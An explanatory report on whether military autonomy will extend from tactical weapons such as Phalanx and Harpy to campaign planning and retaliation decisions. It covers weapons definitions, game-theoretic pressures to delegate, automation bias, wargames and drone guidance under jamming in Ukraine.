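# Will military autonomy move from tactical weapons to operational and strategic decisions?

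## What would it mean for autonomy to move up from tactical to strategic roles?

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon, or of software that directs weapons, to carry out a task using its own sensors and programming, without a person steering it. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Boulanin and Verbruggen's study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences. Most of these systems do narrow jobs very quickly, such as shooting down a rocket seconds before it lands. It is much less certain whether machines will also make larger decisions, such as which targets an air force bombs this month or whether a country answers an attack by striking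 the attacker's capital.

Here, a machine "decides" something when its output determines the outcome without a person having to agree, whether or not the machine has understanding or intent.

### The three levels of war

Armed forces usually sort the decisions of war into three levels. Tactical decisions are about how to win a single fight at one place and time. For example, a drone crew might find an enemy air defence radar and destroy it.

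The crew was hunting radars because a headquarters had planned a month of air attacks, with radars in the first week, airfields in the second, and the railway bridges behind the front after that. Choosing these targets, and which others to leave alone, is part of the operational level, where commanders link many fights into a campaign. The U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual *Campaigning* (1997) describes the essence of this level as deciding when, where and for what purpose to fight or to refuse battle.

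In the third week enemy missiles kill several hundred people in a border city, and the government has to decide whether to hit the enemy's capital in return. A strike might shorten the war or bring a third country into it. Decisions about a war's aims, and about starting, widening or ending it, are strategic. In *AFDP 1*, the U.S. Air Force's basic doctrine, the strategic level covers why and with what a country fights, the operational level covers which actions it takes, in what order and for how long, and the tactical level covers how.

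Soldiers disagree about how many levels of war there are. *Aligning the Sustainment Warfighter Function with FM 3-0* (Simerly, 2022) explains that the US Army's 2022 field manual has four, because it splits the strategic level into a national part and a part for each theatre of war. An essay from the Australian Army Research Centre recounts the opposite complaint, that the operational level is a fallacy, since the theorists of Napoleon's era mostly did without it. The dispute matters little here, because a person or a machine still has to choose between the airfields and the bridges, whatever the level is called.

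The size of a force is a poor guide to whether its effect is tactical or strategic. In the Second World War, only whole armies or fleets could usually produce a strategic effect, while in Somalia, the U.S. Marine Corps notes, a squad or even one person could do it. Small drones can do it too. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine sent quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio link, but operators picked the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026. People also decided whether to mount the raid. A machine can therefore take part in an action of great strategic importance without holding any strategic authority.

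### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The usual starting point is the U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The first version, from 2012, had "human operator" instead of "operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

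This test depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is or on most of what else the weapon does by itself. A missile may navigate, track a moving vehicle and steer through the last stretch of its flight (terminal guidance) and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator selected the target. The operator may select a single target or a specific group, such as "that column of tanks on the road". Specifying only a type of target, such as "any tank of this model in the valley", leaves the selection to the weapon.

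The line can become unclear after launch. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear under the American definitions whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander who approved the attack did not choose those tanks individually.

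A second set of terms describes the person's role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the machine starts attacks while a person watches and can stop them. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the attacks or watches to stop them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and reserves "full autonomy" for "out of the loop". But the directive also counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, because they need no input from the operator once they are active.

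The loop terms can describe how an army uses a weapon as well as how its makers designed it. The South Korean company DODAAM designed a gun turret, the Super aEgis II, to detect, warn and shoot people without help. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added modes with a human in or on the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that, according to the company, every customer now uses the mode in which an operator must enter a password before the turret can fire. The customers have therefore kept engagement authority, the right to decide that a particular target will come under attack, even though the hardware can select and engage targets itself.

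### Machines inside fixed limits

Some armed forces gave machines that authority decades ago, but within limits. Under this bounded autonomy, people confine the machine in advance to a set area, time, type of target and task. Speed is the main reason for accepting it. A tank's protection system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, and no crew member could approve the interception in time.

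Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, is a last line of defence against missiles. When its radar detects an object, its computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum. If all three conditions hold, the gun can fire. People set the speed limits and can adjust them by hand, and a commander decides when to switch the system on. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume guns of this kind normally run with a human on the loop, though they found little public information about the rules navies apply.

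The Patriot, a ground-based missile system, defends a much larger area, where airliners and friendly aircraft may be flying. Its users choose whether to approve each launch or supervise automatic fire, depending on the threat and the circumstances. During operations, crews of such systems generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft so that the computer can mark zones where it is safe to shoot. Many missile defences also send a radio query to an approaching aircraft to check whether it is friendly. A correct reply identifies it as a friend, but an aircraft that does not reply is not necessarily hostile. These precautions have limits, and both Patriot and Phalanx have hit friendly forces.

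Aegis connects a warship's radars and weapons, and it can attack as well as defend. People restrict its fully automatic mode to defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles, which leave the crew very little time to react.

The Harpy fits this group less neatly because it searches for its targets. Israel developed this loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives into its target, after fighting Syrian and other air defences in Lebanon in 1982. Before launch, people set the area, the loitering time and the category of target, which is enemy radar. The Harpy flies to the area by satellite navigation or a programmed route, switches on a seeker that detects radar emissions, and attacks. Preset rules can rank the targets, so that it attacks a secondary one if it cannot find the preferred kind. The original version has no mode in which an operator approves the attack.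 Its maker calls it fully autonomous, and Israel has sold it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Autonomous target search, in which a weapon scans an area for anything that fits its target description and then attacks, is neither new nor purely defensive. It was still rare in 2017, when Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering weapons in service that could do it, all Israeli. The large majority of other loitering weapons were remotely controlled. The United States, Germany and Britain had each started similar projects and dropped them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy over machines choosing targets. The US Air Force reportedly disliked the idea of a weapon it could not control at all times.

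The limits constrain a weapon less when they cover a larger area or a longer time. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the area and time the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Phalanx needs only seconds, but the Harpy NG, a later model of the Harpy, can loiter for nine hours. If a ceasefire began in the second hour, a Harpy NG without a working radio link would keep hunting radars.

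### Flash war and the sceptics' premise

A flash war is a war that starts or escalates because automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and most of the way back up within about half an hour. For example, a patrol drone might misread a manoeuvre and fire. The other side's systems might then hit the drone's launch site, and the first side's software might launch strikes on command posts in response. The two countries could be at war before either cabinet had met, without either having chosen it.

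Sceptics object to the later steps of this story because they assume that machines will decide engagements within limits set by people, but not campaigns or retaliation. If that holds, an automatic exchange of fire should end on its own. Two ships' guns may shoot at incoming missiles faster than their crews can follow, but the guns stop when no more missiles are coming in, and a person would have to order any further step, such as a raid on a harbour.

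The weapons in service in 2017 fit this premise fairly well. Most of those that could select and engage targets were defensive, worked under supervision, and fired by themselves only where people would have been too slow. Even the Harpy fits, since people choose the area and the kind of target. But the premise could be strictly true and still be less reassuring than it seems, because a president who keeps the decision to retaliate may have to make it in a few minutes, after machines have already sunk a ship, using a picture of the battle that other machines put together.

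### Four questions for judging a case

A ship's gun and a system for nuclear retaliation can both be called autonomous. To compare them, we mainly need to know which decision people delegate, over what area and time, whether anyone can call the machine back, and what follows from an error. The last two rows below are imagined cases.

| Example | Decision delegated | Area and time | Can people call it back? | What follows from an error |
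|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile steering to a chosen radar | How to reach the target | Last stretch of flight | Only with a working data link | A miss, or a hit on something nearby |
| Phalanx | Which incoming object to shoot | Around the ship, for seconds | Yes, the crew can stop it | Loss of a friendly aircraft or vessel |
| Harpy | Which radar to attack | A preset area, possibly for hours | The original leaves operators no part after launch | Destruction of the wrong radar, perhaps a neutral country's |
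| Software in charge of a month of air attacks | What to attack, in what order, and when to pause | A theatre of war, for weeks | Yes, between attacks, if people are checking | A campaign that fails its purpose or widens the war |
| Software with authority to strike a capital in retaliation | Whether to widen the war | Another country, within minutes | Not once ballistic missiles are in flight | Mass death in a war that no government chose |

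A weapon's range and potential harm can increase without people delegating more decisions to it. An intercontinental ballistic missile guides itself to a target on another continent, nobody can recall it, and an error could kill millions. Yet people choose the target and give the order to launch, so the missile's only task is to steer.

Flying for longer also doesn't give a weapon a higher role. The Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, can stay in the air for 10 minutes, while the Harpy NG can stay up for nine hours. With the extra time, a weapon can cover more ground and find more possible targets, and there are more chances of a mistake, but the decision is still which radar to attack. Duration starts to change the kind of decision only at the extreme. Weapons allowed to hunt across a whole country for a month would in practice be deciding when and where to fight, which is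 what the Marine Corps means by the operational level.

Authority moves up when a machine, probably software rather than a drone, takes over the choices of a headquarters or government. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes autonomy in the drone from autonomy in orchestration software, which combines sensor data and assigns targets and tasks to many weapons. *Defining Autonomy* expects such software to select and engage targets without a human operator soon, and argues that the Pentagon should count the software itself as an autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon could make that change when it updates its directive on autonomous weapons, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered it to do within 90 days. AI agents, which receive a goal and carry out the steps towards it by themselves, raise the same classification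 problem at an earlier stage if they draft the plans that commanders choose from. According to Just Security, it is unclear where they would fall under the present definitions. A drone that only flies to a set of coordinates looks like an ordinary guided weapon, even if software chose the coordinates and nobody checked them.

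## Why would competition push machine authority upward, and why might it stop?

People who expect machine authority to rise usually argue that rivalry will push armed forces to give up decisions they would rather keep. Hardly anyone argues that software should run a war because it would do so better than a general. Altmann and Sauer set out one of the fuller versions of the rivalry argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. Their reasoning starts with small fights, where it is strongest.

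### Speed, lost links and too few operators

The remote operator of an armed drone has to wait for the picture to arrive, think, and wait again for the command to reach the drone. A drone that decides on board avoids these delays, which gives it a clear advantage over a similar remotely operated drone. Altmann and Sauer expect people to keep a role only where a few seconds of delay on the link, or a few minutes of thought, would not lose the fight.

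An enemy can also jam the radio link or take it over, and a drone that keeps radio silence is harder to find. Commanders who expect to lose contact with a weapon, as both armies in Ukraine do because of jamming, have to decide before launch whether it should then abort its mission or continue without contact. If they let it choose a target after the link fails, they have delegated engagement authority, even if they hoped the link would hold.

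A shortage of people also pushes militaries to give machines more authority. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator needs 40 seconds to study a drone's picture, decide whether the target is legitimate and approve the attack. The operator can handle 15 drones in ten minutes. If 150 drones find targets in that time, 135 will still be waiting, and the operator will need another hour and a half to get through them.

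The army could put ten operators on the job, which is expensive but preserves the same amount of human attention for each attack. The other options all reduce that attention. The army could cut each approval to 4 seconds so that one operator gets through all 150, but 4 seconds is barely enough to look at the picture, let alone notice an ambulance in it. It could have the operator approve targets in batches of ten, which in practice means approving a description of the targets. Or it could let the drones attack without approval.

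A headquarters planning an air campaign works more slowly than a drone operator. Suppose it needs 72 hours to turn the commander's priorities into one day's list of targets, aircraft and tankers. Saving 36 seconds on an approval gave the drone operator back nine-tenths of the time, but it is only 1/7,200 of the headquarters' cycle, and a hundred such savings would total an hour. Software that drafted the whole plan in three hours would matter much more, because the commander could then attack forces that would otherwise have moved by the third day. Crews would still have to fuel and arm the aircraft and fly them for hours, so somebody would have time to read the plan.

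McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on a battlefield within the next few years. McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside" human decisions about proportionate force and sparing civilians. Those decisions concern particular attacks, and extending the argument to campaigns and retaliation requires a reason to rely on machines even when seconds don't matter.

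### The fear that a rival will delegate first

Fear of a rival could lead a country to give machines authority over decisions at any level. In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

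A simple game shows how this fear alone could be enough. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep decisions with people or delegate them to machines. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps control, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping control. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping control. Whatever B does, A does better by delegating, so delegation is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both delegate and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both kept control.

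This comparison assumes that the machines never go wrong. Suppose instead that they sometimes shoot down friendly aircraft or start fights that nobody wanted, and that these accidents reduce the result of whoever delegates by an expected amount, *a*. Delegating then brings 4 − *a*, compared with 3 for keeping control, if the rival keeps control, and 2 − *a*, compared with 1, if the rival delegates. Once *a* exceeds 1, keeping control dominates, so a government would keep people in charge even if it knew that its rival had not.

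The threshold is 1 because delegating is worth 1 in this example, whatever the rival does. It might be worth more against a fast opponent. Suppose a side that keeps slow human decisions while its rival delegates gets 0 instead of 1, and *a* is 1.5. Each side now prefers to keep control if the other does (3 against 2.5), and to delegate if the other delegates (0.5 against 0). This version has two stable outcomes, one where both sides keep control and one where both delegate. A mistaken belief about the rival can lead both to delegate, which leaves each worse off. Work's remarks fit this version better than the prisoner's dilemma.

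Such beliefs are hard to check. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and that the only difference may be a ticked box in its software. They doubt that a state would let inspectors see the software, and even one that did could switch autonomy back on within minutes of the inspection.

One side's accidents also hurt the other. If each side's accidents reduce its own payoff by 0.8 and its rival's by 0.8, delegation still dominates because the loss to the side that delegates is below 1. Each side ends up with 0.4 instead of 3.

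### How large is the accident cost?

Nobody has measured *a*, though there is some evidence about what raises or lowers it. Altmann and Sauer accept that armed forces have a reason to keep people involved, because autonomous weapons could fire on their own side faster than anyone could intervene. The enemy's reaction may be another reason. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, such as an accidental shoot-down. They may want to punish the rival for delegating the decision.

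But armed forces also tolerate many accidents. Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during its development and killed 30 service members, but the Pentagon continued the programme. Under schedule pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

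Governments act on the accident cost they expect, which may be lower than the real one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Pete Hegseth, as US Secretary of Defense, called military AI "a race" in which "speed wins" and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. That amounts to claiming that *a* is below the threshold, although Hegseth was talking about adopting AI across the armed forces, not letting it choose wars.

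The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game in which experts considered collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused them, or agreed and then broke them. They thought the accidents avoided through this restraint were worth more than any advantage lost. But steering clear of a Chinese drone gives up very little, so the game is weaker evidence about cases where restraint might lose a battle.

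The dispute over delegating higher-level decisions is mainly about how the harm from accidents and the advantage of speed change above the tactical level. Errors get far worse, from the loss of one aircraft to a war that no government chose, while speed usually matters less. A few seconds can decide whether a ship survives. Software that ran a campaign might save some hours, and a government deciding whether to retaliate usually gains little from haste. The main exception is an incoming nuclear strike, since ballistic missiles arrive within about 10 to 30 minutes, which is why automated retaliation has had any appeal. If these rough comparisons are right, the harm from accidents grows faster than the value of speed, and delegation should stop somewhere above the tactical level.

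The best reason to doubt this is that faster tactical weapons can pressure senior leaders to decide faster too. *When Speed Kills* (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, examines how autonomous weapons might affect arms races and deterrence. GovAI's summary of a talk on the same subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, also lists crisis instability and escalation during a war as concerns. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) suggests that governments may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That fear could lead them to predelegation, which is permission given in advance to use force under stated conditions.

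In this account, the advantage of speed at the strategic level rises as the fighting below gets faster, even if no leader wanted to hurry. Scharre adds that leaders whose own forces outpace them may also struggle to end a war. But Horowitz has also warned, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. A government that takes this warning seriously might slow its machines down.

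### Does it amount to an arms race?

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to set off an arms race because other states could easily copy them once a leading state deployed them. Autonomy mostly requires software, which people can steal or duplicate, and parts from civilian industry, whereas a nuclear weapon requires ores, centrifuges and a huge state programme. When they wrote, the price of the laser sensors used in self-driving cars had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The number of countries with armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and any country able to build armed drones could probably build a crude autonomous version.

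Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition over AI. He follows the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their competition. Normal growth was 4 to 5 percent a year, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later podcast interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", which depends on which country's armed forces are better at putting the technology to use.

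The numbers support Scharre about the label, but the worry remains, as he acknowledges. The alternative description is a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to make itself safer makes others less safe, and they respond. During the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped drive Germany's programme. Both armies suffered more as a result, and neither gained much military advantage. Scharre suggests that countries could compete in reaction speed in the same way, each automating more to keep up.

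Defence spending is a poor measure of competition to give machines more authority. An army could move a large amount of authority from people to software by changing a setting on weapons it already owns, and its budget would hardly change.

In financial markets, circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too fast, and a regulator can impose them on every trader. Scharre observes, as do Altmann and Sauer, that countries have no regulator above them. They would have to agree on military circuit breakers themselves, probably while suspecting each other of cheating.

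### Prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb, a professor of marketing who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security, dispute game theory's assumption that a machine could do the commander's job if the commander let it. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that AI will make people more important in war, because it replaces only one part of a decision.

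They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank or where a convoy will be in an hour. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. If the tank is parked beside a school, someone has to weigh the value of destroying it against the danger to the children.

Machine learning has made prediction much easier, which should increase the need for judgment and good data. An army that can identify a thousand possible targets a day, instead of ten, has to decide far more often whether an attack is worth it. The enemy will also try to hide or corrupt the data that the army's predictions depend on.

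*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) sorts military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: errors in targeting |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

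If machine authority depends on useful data and clear goals, it would stop rising at about the level the sceptics expect. A missile defence system has a clear goal, and its owners can test it repeatedly. Campaign planning has plenty of data but involves difficult trade-offs. For a decision to widen a war, there is little useful data, and even members of the same cabinet may dispute the goals.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that war with AI will be especially fast. If one side's software solves a problem well, a clever enemy will change the problem. It might use tactics absent from the training data, feed the system false data, or present targets that are morally harder to attack. Such a war could drag on without a clear result. Lindsay (2023) adds in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that the complexity and uncertainty of security competition tend to frustrate ambitious military automation,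 as critics have noticed since the Cold War. Automation works best inside stable institutions with settled procedures, which an enemy has good reason to disrupt.

Part of the reply comes from Goldfarb and Lindsay's own 2020 essay. If people can state in advance what should happen under which conditions, one judgment can cover many cases, and machines can do the rest. In medicine, this is easier when a diagnosis leads straight to a standard treatment and harder for diabetes, where the right treatment depends heavily on the patient.

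The question is then how much of a campaign can be decided by rules set in advance. A commander might tell the software to put radars before airfields, to treat a bridge as worth three supply depots, and to allow no strikes within 500 metres of a hospital. The software could then choose hundreds of targets using these rules. The commander would have exercised judgment only once, possibly weeks before a case in which a rule leads to a terrible choice.

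In practice it may also be hard to keep prediction and judgment apart. An essay on CSIS's Nuclear Network site argues that the line between them will increasingly blur as people make decisions with information that machines have analysed and combined. If a screen shows a building in red with the words "probable command post, high value", somebody has already decided how likely "probable" has to be and what counts as valuable, and the officer looking at the screen might not know who decided or when.

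Goldfarb and Lindsay were also writing about the machine learning of 2020 and 2021, which was mostly good at recognising patterns. Language models now write out the reasons for and against a course of action (a worked-out option for carrying out a mission), which looks much more like judgment. Somebody still has to supply the values, but a tired staff officer might accept the ones already in the draft. So the prediction-and-judgment argument gives a good reason why people should keep the higher decisions, but it is less useful for predicting whether they will.

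### Political control and scarce data

Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of decisions. Horowitz notes that many frightening scenarios require governments to act against what they usually want. Leaders avoid limiting their options on escalation, and a president who has left retaliation to a machine cannot wait a day, accept a private apology or settle for a smaller response. Armed forces want their systems to work, and they particularly want full control of weapons that could cause mass destruction.

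Soldiers are also often too slow to trust new technology, and armies where this is true won't rush to let software run a campaign. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, which probably hurt their army. Almost a decade ago, survey research suggested that ground troops who needed air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

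But the wish to keep political control could speed up delegation to machines in some countries, because not every leader fears them more than officers. An autocrat has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order or turn their weapons on the regime. Horowitz suggests that such a leader might use algorithms to centralise decisions, with a few loyalists running large robotic units from a command post. Authority would then pass from the officers in between to the machines, and the leader would feel more in control.

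Weak nuclear powers are another exception. A country has a secure second strike if it can hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack. Horowitz expects governments that doubt they could do so to take more risks with automation, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be more tempted than others. If they react too slowly, they could lose their whole deterrent. This is the situation in which speed might be worth even very great harm from accidents.

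Sceptics also point to a lack of training data. An algorithm that recognises missile launches has to learn from examples, and Horowitz says there is no large dataset of nuclear attacks. Its makers would have to train it on simulations, which may leave out unusual features of a real attack. Nobody can run repeated trials of a war between two great powers the way a navy can test a ship's gun against hundreds of targets. Past wars also differed in their weapons, governments and aims.

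Governments could object that human leaders have no more experience of nuclear war than the software does. That is true, but people can sometimes reason about a situation they have never met, and can at least notice that it is unfamiliar. A more serious objection is that scarce data makes automation unreliable but doesn't stop a frightened government from wanting it and going ahead. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, sparse data and a clear goal are the conditions for risky automation.

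Horowitz expects trust in a technology to pass through three stages. At first people trust it too much, then disappointment makes them trust it too little, and eventually experience brings their expectations into line with what it can do. The danger to stability is greatest during the early overconfidence. For the rarest decisions, the last stage seems unlikely ever to arrive, because there would be so little experience to learn from.

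Automation could also help a leader who intends to make the decision personally. If software recognised a launch or a false alarm sooner, the leader would have more time to think. Horowitz therefore treats the effect of AI on stability as an open question.

### Delegation that nobody decides on

All of these arguments, including the game, assume that a government chooses to delegate, but it may never face that choice. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system" by changing how people work, without replacing them outright. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, calls the result distributed agency, in which decisions are spread across people and networked systems in many places.

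Suppose a headquarters buys software to sort intelligence reports. A year later the software also ranks targets, and officers check the whole list. The list gets longer, so they check only the top twenty and any targets the software marks as uncertain. Then the enemy starts moving its launchers more often, so the staff cut the checking time from an hour to ten minutes. Each step is sensible and small enough that no minister has to approve it. A human still formally authorises every strike, but the software's ranking now determines most of what the air force bombs.

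Experiments give some reason to expect this. Horowitz recounts work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave people a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The people without the aid did better. Those with it missed events it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. This tendency to trust a machine over better evidence is called automation bias. The drone operator with 4 seconds per approval would have even less chance of catching an error.

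The bias is not inevitable. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it, so training should help. Armed forces could also test whether approval has become a formality by inserting some recommendations known to be wrong and seeing whether officers reject them. The acceptance rate alone is not enough evidence, because officers might accept 995 out of 1,000 recommendations either because the software is excellent or because they aren't checking.

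Gradual delegation seems most likely at the operational level, because a campaign consists of many small choices that software can take over one by one. Going to war is a single, conspicuous act, but the advice behind it could change gradually. Australia's Department of Defence took this possibility seriously enough to fund a research project from 2022 to 2025. Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), which came out of that project, gives recommendations on the use of AI when governments decide whether to use force.

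### RAND's game with thinking machines

No two countries have yet fought a war with machines in charge on both sides, so researchers have simulated one in wargames. RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known example in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if the participants made decisions at that speed.

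The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would much care. Instead, the conflict continued until people died, and Wong said it was "a different game after that".

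The players also used different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. Leaders may not always want to keep full control, because visibly giving some up in a crisis can be a threat, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. A government might therefore delegate even when it does not need to react quickly. The signal could easily fail, however. Wong and her colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

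A single game can reveal a possibility its designers had overlooked, which is why Wong values games, but it cannot show how likely that possibility is. With different players, or a crisis somewhere else, the machines might have stopped after the first exchange. The machines were also imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what people in 2020 or earlier thought such machines would do. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without fast machines. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks called for more games of this kind, designed like scientific experiments.

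CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games from early 2023. The researchers designed the games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. This information had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally responded by combining several instruments of power, whatever they believed about the rival's AI.

That is better evidence than one game can offer, but it concerns a different question. The CSIS players had to respond to a rival with an uncertain amount of AI, whereas RAND's players faced autonomous systems that moved faster than they could. Machine speed could be dangerous even if just knowing that a rival has AI changes little. RAND recommended further games at the operational and strategic levels.

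## How far has jamming in Ukraine led drones to find their own targets?

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the steering commands travel by radio. A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the same frequencies, so the receivers cannot pick out the real signal. The pilot loses the video or the controls, and the drone usually drifts off or crashes. Jammers can block satellite navigation in the same way.

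CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect one valuable object, such as a tank, to a range of about 200 or 300 metres. Larger ones, which need big generators, disrupt a much wider area. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when a drone drops low for its final approach.

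Operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeeded only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots typically managed 30 to 50 percent. Jamming was only one reason; the signal could also lag by two or three seconds, making a moving truck hard to hit. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, arrived excited about the technology and left "a bit disillusioned", according to Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

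### Responses that leave the target to a person

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a long, thin cable that unreels behind the drone and carries video and commands. The pilot keeps full control until impact, so the drone makes no decisions itself. But the cable's weight reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight, according to the 2026 CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

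Drones with terminal guidance still use a radio link, but they don't need it for the final approach. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming interrupts the link on the way, cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target on the screen and locks on to it, and the onboard computer flies the rest of the way. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course towards a weak spot in the armour.

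This works against portable jammers because the pilot can lock on from outside their range. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The drone's computer takes over for the last 500 metres. In the test, the pilot locked on to a car that a colleague was driving and let go of the control stick, and the drone followed the car by itself.

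Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, follows a moving patch of high contrast that the operator has marked. Its software does not distinguish a tank from a bus, so the operator has to identify the target correctly.

Onboard guidance seems to make drones much more accurate. CSIS's Ukraine study reports that it raised the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones on average for one hit at a 12 percent success rate, and 1.3 at 75 percent. But they come from interviews, partly with companies that sell the systems, and nobody compared similar missions with and without guidance. A strike also counted as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may disable a tank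 without destroying it.

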